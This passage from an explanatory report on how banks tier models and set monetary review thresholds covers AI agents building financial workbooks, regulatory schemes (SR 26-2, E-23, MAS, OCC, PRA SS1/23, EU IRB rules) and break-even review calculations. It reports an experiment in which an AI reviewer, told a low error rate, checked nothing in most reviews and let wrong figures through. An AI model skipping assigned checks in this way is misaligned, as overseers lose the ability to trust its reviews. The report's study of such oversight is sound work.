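None of these examples is an agent that builds a financial model, and some uses fall between the profiles. For example, if an agent handles sensitive loan records but a person approves everything it produces, the sensitivity of the records suggests a tier above the third, while the human approval suggests the third.

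The tiers are also somewhat circular. A bank classifies its uses of AI partly to decide how much human oversight they need, but the profiles already reflect the oversight in place. If a bank puts an agent in Tier 3 because an employee must approve its work, then drops the approval because Tier 3 is only moderate, the agent no longer fits Tier 3. MAS's proposal to assess materiality both before and after controls would avoid this, since the first assessment shows what could happen without the employee's approval.

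### The schemes factor by factor

The table compares the factors in each scheme. The Singapore column describes the proposed version.

| Factor | SR 26-2 | E-23 | MAS proposal | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the institution rates | The model | The model | The AI use, system or model | The AI use |
| Money at stake | Exposure | Portfolio size and growth | Part of impact | Financial impact |
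| Use | Purpose | Business use, regulatory risk | Compliance impact, reliance | Consequence of the decision |
| Complexity | Inherent risk | Complexity | Complexity | Explainability |
| Data | Quality and limits, under inherent risk | Reliability | Problems with data, under complexity | Sensitivity |
| Autonomy | No separate factor | Level of autonomy | Overlaps with reliance | Autonomy, permissions |
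| Effect on customers | No separate factor | Customer effects | Part of impact | Customer impact |
| Reversibility | No separate factor | No separate factor | No separate factor | Reversibility |

For an AI-built model, the largest practical difference between the schemes is how they treat data. Three of them consider whether the data are good enough. The OCC's classification factor is instead data sensitivity, meaning the harm that could come from exposing or misusing the data. A valuation that an agent built from public company filings would therefore score low on this factor even if every figure came from the wrong year. The OCC covers data quality elsewhere in its framework, but a bank that copied only the tiering factors would leave data quality out of its ratings.

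### Materiality in the accounts

Accountants also use the word "material", but they apply it to misstatements or omissions in published accounts. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, explained the test in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 in 1999. A matter is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person reading the accounts would consider it important.

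Many companies and auditors had treated errors of less than 5% as immaterial, as a rule of thumb. The SEC staff accepted 5% as a preliminary step but rejected it as a substitute for examining all the circumstances. Under the bulletin, a small error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, affects compliance with a loan agreement or regulatory requirement, or increases managers' pay. Companies must consider errors both separately and together, because several small ones can add up to a material one.

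Suppose the invented bank earns $800 million a year before tax. Five per cent of that is $40 million, so the $0.8 million shortfall in the reserve, 0.1% of profit, is far below the rule of thumb. But suppose analysts expected exactly $800 million and the bank reported $800.3 million, when the correct reserve would have given $799.5 million. The error would then have turned a missed forecast into a met one, and the bank could not dismiss it as too small to matter.

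The current output of a model is a poor guide to the largest error it could cause. If the correct reserve is $8 million, the model can understate it by at most $8 million, which is less than 5% of profit, but there is no such limit on an overstatement. If the agent misplaces the decimal point and uses a loss rate of 20% instead of 2%, the reserve becomes $80 million, an overstatement of $72 million, or 9% of profit.

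An accountant usually judges whether an error is material after someone has found it, while a bank rates a model's materiality before anyone knows whether the model contains an error, to decide how closely to check it. The bank can use accounting materiality to help set that rating, but not for models whose results never reach the accounts, such as one that values a company the bank decides not to buy.

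### The credit loss model under each scheme

No supervisor has classified a case like the running example, so the following ratings are interpretations.

Under SR 26-2, the credit loss model has modest exposure, because the loan book is 0.5% of the bank's assets. Its purpose raises its materiality, since the bank uses the reserve to manage credit risk and report its results. Its inherent risk is mixed because the formula is simple but the result depends on a single loss rate, and the bank may have no record of why the agent chose the data behind that rate. A middle materiality class seems right, with most of the validation devoted to the loss rate.

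A Canadian bank would probably reach a similar rating under E-23. The small portfolio, the simple calculation and the finished workbook's lack of autonomy lower the rating, but the workbook's use in financial reporting and the doubtful data raise it. Rapid growth in the loan book would raise it further.

In Singapore, the bank would assess its use of the agent under the proposed headings of impact, complexity and reliance. The impact is moderate, and the complexity is considerable because nobody can fully trace how a language model arrives at its assumptions. Reliance is low if a specialist derives the loss rate separately before the finance department books the reserve, and high if the department books the agent's figure without that check.

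The OCC's tiers also apply to the agent's use. Tier 3 is the closest match if a person must approve the workbook and the bank can still correct the reserve. But there is a good case for Tier 2, because the reserve depends heavily on the agent's work and the agent reads borrowers' records. Tier 4 does not fit because its profile excludes access to customer or financial data, even though its examples include code assistance. If the agent could post the reserve to the ledger without approval, Tier 2 would be the minimum.

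The bank needs one rating for its use of an agent and another for each model the agent writes, and it should base how thoroughly it reviews a model on that model's rating, not the agent's tier. For example, an agent that sees no customer data and only writes code on request resembles the Tier 4 examples, but an analyst could use its code to calculate the losses on the bank's entire mortgage book.

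### A small model for a regulatory return

Suppose the invented bank is winding down $20 million of farm loans and must report their expected losses to its supervisor every quarter. An agent built the two-sheet workbook that produces the estimate, and the bank uses it for nothing else. At a 2% loss rate, the estimate is $400,000, so a 10% error would change the reported figure by $40,000.

The loans are 0.025% of the bank's assets, so the workbook is trivial by exposure alone. But it is used to meet a regulatory requirement, a purpose the US agencies generally associate with greater risk. OSFI counts regulatory risk, and MAS proposed to count effects on compliance. The bank should therefore not treat the model as immaterial merely because the portfolio is small.

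Regulatory use alone does not put the workbook in the top class. A bank that put every regulatory workbook there would have its best validators reviewing farm loan calculations. Considering inherent risk helps the bank decide how much review is needed. It can require independent validation because of the workbook's purpose, but keep it to a few hours because the calculation is simple. It should do more if the supervisor compares the estimate with a limit that the bank is close to, since even $40,000 could then change the outcome.

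### A large portfolio with a trivial model

The bank also has $30 billion of mortgages. A workbook estimates the losses by multiplying the total by a flat rate of 0.1%, which gives a reserve of $30 million. If the correct rate is 0.12%, the reserve is $6 million too low. A difference of 0.02 percentage points would therefore cause an error more than seven times the one in the running example.

The bank might argue that one multiplication is simple arithmetic, so the workbook falls under financial reporting controls and the question of materiality under SR 26-2 does not arise. If the bank accepts that the workbook is a model, its materiality is high because the exposure is very large. The complexity is minimal, but the agencies consider how critical the assumptions are as well as how many there are, and here the whole result depends on one, the 0.1%. A validator could spend far longer testing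 that assumption than checking the formula.

A large portfolio does not always mean large exposure, however. Suppose another workbook predicts how many mortgage customers will call the bank next month. It covers the same $30 billion of loans, but the bank uses it only to schedule call-centre staff, and a bad forecast might cost $200,000 a year in overtime. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions. Portfolio size is one way to measure it, but the cost of a wrong decision is a much better measure for this workbook.

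### A low-value model used a thousand times

Finally, suppose an agent builds a workbook that estimates the resale value of a used van, which the bank takes as security for a small business loan. The bank uses the workbook for 1,000 loans a year, averaging $50,000 each, so the loans total $50 million a year even though each use looks unimportant.

The effect of repetition depends on the kind of error. If the estimates are right on average and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of $5,000, the errors largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is

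$5,000 × √1,000 ≈ $158,000.

If a faulty formula instead overstates every van by $5,000, nothing cancels out, and the total error is

$5,000 × 1,000 = $5 million.

The bank should therefore base the workbook's exposure on its total use. It could let staff start using the workbook as an immaterial model, record each use, and rate the workbook again once the loans reach a preset total. This would follow the agencies' advice to monitor the conditions in which an immaterial model may become material.

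The problem is harder to see if the agent writes a new workbook for every loan. The inventory then lists a thousand models of $50,000 each or, more likely, omits them all. If the agent makes the same mistake each time, the loss is still $5 million. SR 26-2 covers this under aggregate risk, since the workbooks share a method. The OCC's framework does not imply a requirement to aggregate AI risk, so a bank that relied only on the framework's tiers could rate each use as minor and miss the total. To find the common error, the bank would need to record which agent and instructions produced each workbook and examine a sample of the workbooks together.

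## How a monetary threshold decides which models need review

A monetary threshold is an amount of money, or a percentage of a financial total, above which a model needs stricter review or more senior approval. It is quick to apply because an analyst only has to compare two numbers. Setting it is harder because the bank has to choose which amount to measure and then how high the threshold should be.

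### Which amount to measure

The simplest measure is the amount a model covers, such as the size of a loan portfolio or the price of a company. A bank can also measure the possible misstatement, which is how far off a line in its balance sheet or profit and loss statement would be if the model were wrong. It can measure the effect on profit, though some misstatements don't change profit because they only move money between lines. Or it can measure the effect on capital, the bank's own funds, which absorb losses and which supervisors require it to keep above a minimum.

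These measures can rank the same models very differently. The table shows four workbooks at the invented bank, each with one plausible error. All effects are before tax.

| Workbook and assumed error | Amount covered | Misstatement | Effect on profit | Effect on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit losses: the loss rate is a tenth too low | $400 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
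| Sorting of income: $30 million of interest appears as fees | $600 million | $30 million | None | None |
| Call-centre staffing: the forecast of calls is poor | $30 billion | None | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Capital requirement: property loans look too safe | $2 billion | None | None | $80 million |

In the last row, the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its loans after weighting them for risk. The workbook weights the loans at 100% instead of 150%, so it gives a requirement of $160 million when the right figure is $240 million.

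Suppose the bank requires review of any workbook that covers more than $1 billion or exceeds $10 million on any other measure. The credit loss workbook is within every limit, so it needs no review. The income workbook needs review only because of the misstatement, and the staffing workbook only because of the amount covered. The capital workbook exceeds two of the limits, but a bank that looked only at profit would not review it.

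Every column except the amount covered depends on the error the bank assumes. If the bank assumes the earlier decimal-point error, which produced a 20% loss rate, the credit loss workbook is off by $72 million, well over three of the limits. The amount covered requires no such assumption, so it is the easiest measure to apply and the hardest to dispute, but it is also the least closely related to the loss the bank wants to avoid.

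### The break-even value

Below some value, a review costs more than it saves. To find that value, let c be the cost of a review, V the amount the model covers and p the chance that it contains a consequential error. Let s be the loss from such an error as a share of V. Without a review, the bank expects to lose p × s × V on average. Reviewers with a detection rate of d find that share of the errors in time to correct them, so review pays when

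p × d × s × V > c.

Dividing both sides by p × d × s gives the threshold:

V* = c / (p × d × s).

Suppose a review takes 40 hours at $150 an hour, so c is $6,000. One model in five has a consequential error, reviewers find 60% of the errors, and an error costs 0.2% of the amount covered. Then

V* = $6,000 / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.002) = $25 million.

At the $25 million threshold, the expected loss is $10,000 without a review. A review reduces that loss to $4,000 but costs $6,000, so the bank is indifferent. If only one model in twenty has a consequential error, the threshold rises to $100 million.

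Factories have long used the same reasoning. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the damage later, and otherwise should inspect none. In Deming's example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing saved money only if more than 1% were bad. The actual share was 0.015%, but the company tested every circuit and wasted $17.76 on each 60-circuit television. Deming's threshold is an error rate because a defect costs the same in every part of one type. Financial models differ in value, so a bank can instead calculate a threshold value for review.

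Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derived a similar rule for bank transfers. The bank acts when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of acting divided by the amount. If the probability is 10% and an investigation costs €10, the break-even transfer is €100. They assume that an investigation always stops the fraud and that the bank otherwise loses the whole amount, so their formula needs no d or s. Neither assumption suits a financial model, so leaving out d and s would set the threshold far too low.

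Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore compares the chance of an error before and after review. If 5% of models are wrong and reviewers find 60% of the errors, 2% remain wrong. If reviewers also introduce errors into another 1%, review lowers the error rate by two percentage points instead of three, and the threshold rises from $100 million to $150 million.

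The cost of review may grow with value too, since holding up a large deal usually costs more than holding up a small one. Amazon's fraud system, which Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe, counts the profit lost when an investigation stops an honest order. At a 10% profit margin, their formula lets an order through at any price if the probability of fraud is below 10%. In the bank's case, suppose the delay from a review costs 0.01% of V on top of the $6,000. The threshold becomes

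$6,000 / (0.00024 − 0.0001) ≈ $43 million.

If the delay cost 0.024% of V or more, review would not pay at any value.

### How long a review should take

So far the review has been a fixed package of 40 hours, but a bank can also vary its length. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is 40 hours, a 40-hour review finds 63% of errors, close to the rate in the example. Ignoring the cost of repairs, and with one model in five wrong, the length that minimises the total of review costs and expected losses is

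t = 40 × ln(V / $15 million) hours.

Review is now worth its cost from $15 million instead of $25 million, because a short review is an option. A $25 million model should get about 20 hours and a $400 million model about 131, with each doubling of value adding about 28. This supports setting several thresholds, with longer reviews at each higher one. The exact hours mean little, since Lijo notes that they no longer grow with the logarithm of the model's value if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve.

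### When the error rate is unknown

A bank that has just started using an agent has no record from which to estimate p. Suppose it thinks error rates of 5% and 20% are equally likely. The bank should use their average, 12.5%, because the savings from review are proportional to p. This gives a threshold of $40 million. Averaging the two thresholds, $25 million and $100 million, would give $62.5 million and leave too many models without review.

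Underestimating the error rate is also worse than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, a tenfold underestimate costs almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate, as long as the reviewer still does some checking. Lijo tested a low estimate on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer knew this, no errors reached the final briefs. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment used planted errors and one AI model whose instructions spelled out its costs, so it does not measure how people would behave.

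The bank can also learn p as it reviews models. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, showed that a factory that knows p should inspect either a whole batch or none of it, while a factory that doesn't know p should decide after each item whether to continue, based on the number of defects so far. By analogy, the bank would review every model of a new kind at first and stop only once their record was good enough.

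As a rule of thumb, after n checks without an error, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For a $50 million model in the running example, review costs more than it saves once the error rate p falls below 10%, so the bank would need about 30 clean checks. But its reviewers find only 60% of errors, which raises the number to about 50 clean reviews. For a $400 million model, the break-even error rate is 1.25%, so the bank would need about 400 clean reviews before it could stop reviewing such models. Lonkar warns that such counts assume independent cases, and that documents from one template are not independent. Fifty workbooks that one agent wrote from one set of instructions may therefore count as far fewer than fifty independent tests.

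### The argument for a value threshold, premise by premise

A threshold based on the amount covered makes sense if the following premises are true:

1. The loss from an error grows with the amount covered.
2. Large and small models are about equally likely to be wrong.
3. Models fail separately.
4. The bank knows the amount before it uses the model.

If so, the bank does best to review models from largest to smallest, stopping at V*. In practice, each premise has exceptions that the rules around the threshold need to cover.

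Loss grows with value fairly reliably among models that do the same job, such as credit loss workbooks for different portfolios. Across different jobs this can fail badly, as with the staffing forecast. The opposite case, where an important model falls below the threshold, is more dangerous. The bank's quarterly return on its farm loans covers $20 million, under the $25 million line, but supervisors rely on it. The usual remedy is a purpose override, a rule that requires review for certain uses whatever the amount. The list of uses has to stay short, because the threshold saves little work if most models qualify for the override.

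**A single threshold assumes that error rates are similar across sizes.** However, a small amount can need a complex model, as with the bank's $2 million derivative. Analysts may also take more care over large portfolios, which would leave small models with a higher error rate. The bank can set a separate threshold for each class of inherent risk. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold would be $12.5 million for a class in which 40% of models are wrong and $100 million for one in which 5% are wrong. On a plot of value against the probability of error, the ideal boundary would be a curve. Butler and colleagues found a similar curve for fraud, a hyperbola, and approximated it with straight segments in the live system. A few risk classes would approximate the bank's curve.

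**Models fail separately.** Suppose an agent writes 40 workbooks that cover $10 million each, and each has a 20% chance of an error that costs $20,000. If the errors are independent, about eight workbooks will be wrong, the expected loss is $160,000, and the total will rarely exceed $300,000. If a single flaw would affect all 40, the expected loss is the same, but there is a 20% chance of losing $800,000 and an 80% chance of losing nothing.

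A review is also worth more when models share a flaw. Reviewing one independent workbook saves $2,400 on average, less than half the cost of the review. If one review can reveal a flaw in all 40 workbooks, it saves $96,000. The bank should therefore have a cumulative limit that requires a review once the total amount for all models sharing an agent, a set of instructions or a data source passes the threshold.

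Evidence from forecasting suggests that shared errors are common. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same language model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using agents from different vendors may help less than expected. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions about future events. Errors in spreadsheet formulas may be less correlated than forecasting errors, but a bank would be unwise to assume so without checking.

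A monetary threshold depends on knowing the value beforehand, which isn't possible if the amount comes from the model itself. If an agent values a company at $24 million when the right figure is $40 million, the error puts the workbook under the $25 million line, so nobody reviews it. The bank should use an amount that the model does not produce, such as a loan balance in the ledger or the seller's asking price.

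The amount can also grow after the bank has classified the model. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends considering further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, but growth within the same application is easier to overlook. Software could compare each model's recorded amount with the ledger every month and reclassify the model when the amount crosses the threshold.

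### Splitting to stay under a limit

Splitting means dividing one item into smaller ones that each fall below a limit. Suppose an analyst has an agent estimate the losses on a $100 million portfolio. A single workbook for the whole portfolio needs a review, but five workbooks covering $20 million each fall below the limit and don't need one, even though the loans and formulas are the same. The analyst may not be trying to avoid review, since an agent can write one workbook per region as easily as one for the whole country.

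The closest evidence on how people respond to such limits comes from public purchasing and bank lending. *Recurrent losers* (2026) examines Philippine public works, where a contract's budget determines how senior an official must approve it. In one congressional term, budgets were just below an approval limit for 10% of contracts in markets with no sign of sham bidding, and for 22% of contracts where a habitual winner faced a bidder that habitually lost to it. Before the government introduced one of the limits, 150 million pesos, few contracts had budgets just below that amount.

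Deliberate splitting may be a smaller part of the problem than later growth. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found an excess of Colombian contracts just below the threshold that requires a tender. These contracts were slightly more likely than smaller ones to have a similar purchase from the same supplier within 45 days, but splitting explained little of the excess. About 49% of them received an addition after the award, compared with 44% of contracts just above the threshold, though this difference is within the margin of error. An addition of more than a few percent takes such a contract over the threshold after the agency has avoided the tender. Monthly reclassification would catch this growth, but a cumulative limit would not.

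People inside banks also respond to limits. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* describes a lender that based decisions on fixed data and paid its loan officers by volume. The officers increasingly made several attempts to get an application over the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. An analyst can ask an agent for a fifth version of a workbook with almost no effort, so a bank should log every run, not just the last.

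Review can also change what people submit. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that internal control led loan officers to propose inflated credit ratings for small businesses. If analysts behave similarly, the error rate among models subject to review will be a poor guide to the rate among other models.

A bank can look for gaming by comparing the number of models up to 5% below the threshold with the number just above it. It can also reduce the incentive to stay just under the threshold, for example by reviewing every model over $25 million, half of those between $15 million and $25 million, and a few below $15 million, chosen at random.

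### Many small models and sampling below the line

When a model took a person several days to build, a bank could build only a limited number of small ones. AI agents largely remove that limit. Suppose the bank's staff generate 1,000 workbooks a year, each covering $5 million. Together the workbooks cover $5 billion, five times as much as one large model covering $1 billion. Using the original figures, their expected loss is $2 million a year, compared with $400,000 for the large model. Under the threshold, the large model goes to a reviewer and none of the small ones do.

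Reviewing all 1,000 models would cost $6 million and save only $1.2 million. The bank may also not have enough reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not expand just because agents produce more. If reviewers are scarce, the true cost of a review includes the benefit of the review they had to skip. For example, if the bank can review models only down to $60 million, reviewing the first model it skips would have saved about $14,400, so c is effectively $14,400, not $6,000.

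The bank could try to make each review cheaper. If a standard layout cut the cost to $600 without lowering the detection rate, the threshold would fall to $2.5 million and all 1,000 reviews would be worth their cost. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that regulated firms using AI tools can afford full review where checking an output costs much less than producing it, as with extracting fields from documents, but not where checking takes nearly as much work as making the judgement. A reviewer can compare loan balances with the ledger cheaply, but deciding whether a loss rate suits the next recession remains expensive.

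The bank could instead review a random sample of the small workbooks. According to SPC for Excel, "no inspection" in Deming's rule still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Reviewing 50 of the 1,000 workbooks would cost $300,000 and should find about six errors. Correcting those six would save only $60,000. To break even, the review would have to save another $240,000 by revealing mistakes that the other 950 workbooks share, which is plausible if one agent wrote them all but much less so if their errors are unrelated.

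The selection needs to be random because a targeted search can find only the kinds of error it is designed to find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main US food assistance programme. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, and officials reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for reducing errors. If officials also gave some unflagged cases an ordinary review, 25 did. Even if the AI had flagged every error it was able to detect, reviewing only flagged cases would not have exposed the kinds it could not detect.

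The bank should decide in advance what a bad sample will trigger. If reviewers find errors in 12 of the 50 workbooks instead of the expected six, the true error rate is probably about 40%, since reviewers find only 60% of the errors. At $5 million each, the other 950 workbooks would still be too small to review individually. The bank would do better to stop using them, correct the agent's instructions or source data, and have the agent rebuild them.

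## How banks set tiers and thresholds

A break-even calculation gives a bank one amount for one kind of model. A bank with hundreds of models usually sorts them into tiers, each with its own standard of review, using monetary cut-offs along with other criteria. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) points out that the 2011 US guidance offered no method for tiering. SR 26-2 endorses a risk-based approach but leaves the design to each bank. Drawing on their experience as consultants, former supervisors and heads of model risk teams, Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian report in *Model risk tiering* that many of the risk managers they talk to are unaware of standard practices.

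### Building the scheme

Most tiering schemes are scorecards or matrices. A scorecard gives a model points for each factor and adds them up. A matrix rates materiality and complexity separately and assigns a tier to each combination.

The choice matters most for lopsided models. Suppose the invented bank gives each model one to three points for materiality and one to three for complexity. Its mortgage workbook, a single multiplication applied to $30 billion of loans, gets three and one. Its model of a $2 million derivative gets one and three. Both have four points, so a scorecard puts them in the same tier, although the first covers 15,000 times as much money. With a matrix, the bank can separate them:

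| Materiality | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Low | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

The bank then needs cut-offs for materiality. Suppose it rates a model's materiality low if the model covers less than 0.1% of the bank's assets and high if it covers more than 1%. The bank has $80 billion in assets, so the cut-offs are $80 million and $800 million, and the $400 million credit loss workbook has medium materiality. The workbook's formula is simple but its data are doubtful, so medium complexity seems fair. Together, these ratings put it in Tier 2.

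Percentage thresholds adjust as the bank grows or shrinks. If the bank sold businesses until it had $30 billion in assets, the same loan book would be 1.3% of the total and the workbook would move to Tier 1. That is reasonable, because a given loss would hurt the smaller bank more, but it means re-rating models that nobody has changed. Fixed amounts are easier for analysts to remember, but inflation pushes more models above them over the years.

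Overrides correct a model's tier when the monetary amount alone would put it in the wrong one. An upward override could put every model used for a regulatory return, such as the farm loan workbook, in Tier 2 or higher. A downward override could lower the tier of the call-centre forecast, which covers a large portfolio but has little money at stake. A lower tier means less work for the model's owner, so it makes sense to require a validator's agreement for every downward override.

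Finally, the bank has to check that its validators have enough time for the reviews its tiers require. Suppose its ten validators have a total of 15,000 hours a year to review 30 Tier 1 models at 200 hours each and 200 Tier 2 models at 40 hours each. Those reviews take 14,000 hours, which leaves enough time for 25 spot checks in Tier 3. If AI agents double the number of Tier 2 models, the total rises to 22,000 hours. The bank can hire more validators, raise the cut-offs or shorten each Tier 2 review to about 22 hours. Under Lijo's search model, with an average of 40 hours to find an error, the shorter reviews would find about 43% of errors instead of 63%.

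### What each tier triggers

A tier has no effect until the bank attaches duties to it. The invented bank might use these:

| Duty | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | Validators test the data, method and code, and build a second model for comparison | Validators test the main assumptions and formulas | A colleague checks the workbook; validators sample some |
| Approver | Model risk committee | Head of model risk | Model owner |
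| Repeat validation | Every year | Every two years | After a major change or if the amount crosses a cut-off |
| Monitoring | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
| Record of an agent's work | All instructions, runs and rejected versions | Final instructions and data sources | Name of the agent and the files it changed |

Validators of an AI-built model will often need the last row, although tiering policies don't normally include it. If an analyst ran the agent five times and kept the version with the lowest reserve, the finished workbook contains no record of the other four runs.

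### SS1/23 in the United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects banks to combine materiality and complexity in a similar way. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Other banks may follow it voluntarily. It does not apply to insurers or credit unions.

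The PRA expects banks to assess a model's materiality by considering its size, which they can measure by exposure, book or market value, or number of customers. They should also consider the model's purpose, its importance to decisions and its potential effect on the bank's solvency and financial performance. The PRA sets no thresholds, so each bank chooses its own.

Complexity covers whatever makes a model more likely to go wrong, such as poor data, the choice of method, faulty implementation and heavy use. The PRA says these factors affect a model's inherent risk. For newer techniques, a bank may also consider whether people can predict and explain the model's behaviour, and whether the data or the designer introduced bias. On that basis, a bank could give an AI-built workbook a higher complexity rating when nobody can explain the agent's assumptions, even if the formulas are simple.

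The PRA expects a model's tier to determine how rigorously and how often a bank validates it, and what monitoring and other controls the bank applies. A bank's policies should name the committees or individuals who approve models, and its board should challenge the outputs of the most material ones. Validators should independently reassess each model's tier and check the information behind it. This guards against the easiest way to evade tiering, which is for the model's owner to understate the portfolio's size or the importance of the model's purpose in the inventory.

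In *LIAF01/26* (2026), the PRA kept the tiering principle but made two small changes, effective 23 April 2026. It clarified that a bank does not have to meet SS1/23 to get permission to use an internal model. A bank that gets permission for the first time has 12 months to comply. Banks with permission must now assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 instead of a separate 2018 statement.

Banks do not always follow their own tiering policies. The PRA discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025, and its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe policies that did not match the firms' model inventories. For example, a policy might require a complexity rating of at least medium for every AI model while the inventory lists such models as low. Software could find such mismatches in seconds by comparing the two.

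The PRA also found that policies often tied the frequency of monitoring to the tier but mostly set no numerical limits. It warned that six-monthly checks may be too infrequent for a model that recalibrates itself. An ordinary AI-built workbook does not recalibrate itself, but having an agent rebuild it every month has much the same effect.

### Thresholds in EU law for credit models

Banks choose most of their own thresholds, but EU law sets some for changes to credit models. With a supervisor's permission, an EU bank can use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. These estimates determine the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans adjusted for risk. Its minimum capital is a percentage of that total, so changing a model can change how much capital the bank must hold.

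The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts such changes by how far they reduce risk-weighted assets for credit risk:

- A bank needs permission if the change cuts the whole group's total by 1.5%, or the total for the loans that the model covers by 15% or more.
- It must notify its supervisor at least two months in advance if the change cuts the total for the model's loans by at least 5%.
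- It can report other changes afterwards, at least once a year.

The regulation also lists kinds of change that need permission or advance notice whatever their size. When in doubt, the bank must choose the stricter category, and it may not split a material change into several smaller ones.

The two percentages for permission use the same fall with different denominators:

share of group = (old − new) / group total

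share of model = (old − new) / old

Here "old" and "new" are the risk-weighted assets before and after the change, both calculated for the same set of the model's loans on the same date.

Suppose an EU bank has €50 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, of which €4 billion comes from small business loans. An agent rewrites the model for these loans, and their risk-weighted assets fall to €3.5 billion. The fall of €500 million is 1% of the group total and 12.5% of the model's total. If the change is not on the list, the bank can go ahead without permission but must give two months' notice. If the risk-weighted assets fell to €3.4 billion instead, the fall would be exactly 15% of the model's total and the bank would need permission.

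The next table gives the smallest fall that triggers each duty for models of different sizes at this bank.

| Model's risk-weighted assets | Two months' notice | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | €100 million | €300 million (15% of model) |
| €4 billion | €200 million | €600 million (15% of model) |
| €10 billion | €500 million | €750 million (1.5% of group) |
| €20 billion | Permission applies first | €750 million (1.5% of group) |

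If a model covers less than a tenth of the group's risk-weighted assets, a change to it reaches the 15% limit before the 1.5% group limit, because 15% of a tenth is 1.5%. For larger models, the change reaches the group limit first. Using both limits means that banks review large changes to small models, which may barely affect the group total, as well as small percentage changes to very large models, which may stay below 15%.

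### Why a fall triggers review

A bank can make a model change that raises its capital requirement by 20% without permission, as long as the change is not on the list. A fall is more dangerous because it lets the bank hold less capital against the same loans. In the example, with a capital requirement of 8%, a €600 million fall in risk-weighted assets would reduce the capital the bank must hold by €48 million. The bank could lend against that money or pay it to shareholders, and it would then no longer be available if the old model turned out to be right.

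The bank also has less reason to look for errors in its favour. Managers would probably investigate if a faulty formula raised the requirement by €48 million, but they might accept a fall of the same size without question. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, holds that supervisors should generally review significant falls in the requirement.

The trigger has three weaknesses. The new model calculates its own effect, so an error in the model can keep the calculated fall in risk-weighted assets under the limit. A change can also lower the risk weights of bad loans and raise those of good ones, which makes the model worse but leaves the total unchanged. And since agents can produce new versions with little effort, a bank could in theory keep asking for one that reduces risk-weighted assets by 14.9%.

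Small changes can add up as well. If a bank makes five changes over two years and each cuts a model's risk-weighted assets by 4%, none of them reaches even the 5% limit, but the combined fall is

1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5%.

The ban on splitting covers this if the five changes are really one, but may not if they are unrelated. The PRA's slides recommend that banks track the cumulative effect of non-material changes, which would cover unrelated changes too.

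### The EBA's revision

On 30 March 2026 the EBA published a draft revision, the *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026). The draft keeps the 1.5%, 15% and 5% limits for model changes. It would become law only after the European Commission endorses it.

The EBA mainly wants to revise the list of changes that need permission. The old rules required permission for too many changes, which strained supervisors and delayed improvements. Industry respondents complained that some approvals took several years. Under the draft, many changes on the list would require only advance notice unless they breach a percentage limit. These include improving data quality and, in most cases, adding a new variable that predicts default.

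Some changes would still need permission whatever their effect on capital, such as switching from a simple linear model to a random forest or a neural network. If an analyst asks an AI agent only to improve the model's accuracy, the agent might well make that switch.

Under the draft, a bank would also need permission to extend a model to new loans if their risk-weighted assets equalled 15% or more of those the model already covered. This limit is based on growth because the model may work badly on loans it was not built for. The €4 billion model in the example would reach the limit if the new loans added €600 million of risk-weighted assets.

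The EBA also considered relying on the percentages alone. It estimated that about 70% of the changes classed as material over the previous three years would then no longer have counted, and called that reduction unwarranted. Not all of those changes were necessarily dangerous, since the EBA thinks the old list was too long. But the estimate is good evidence that a bank should not rely only on monetary effect to decide what to review. One reason the EBA gives is that a fundamental change in how a model ranks borrowers may show its effect only at another stage of the business cycle.

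Lowering the limits would not have solved the problem either. According to the EBA, lower limits would have captured changes that nobody had ever classed as material, most of them false positives.

Similarly, a bank would have to give advance notice of a change that clearly makes its validators more lenient, such as dropping a test of the model's predictions without replacing it. It could report a stricter test after introducing it.

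### The London Whale

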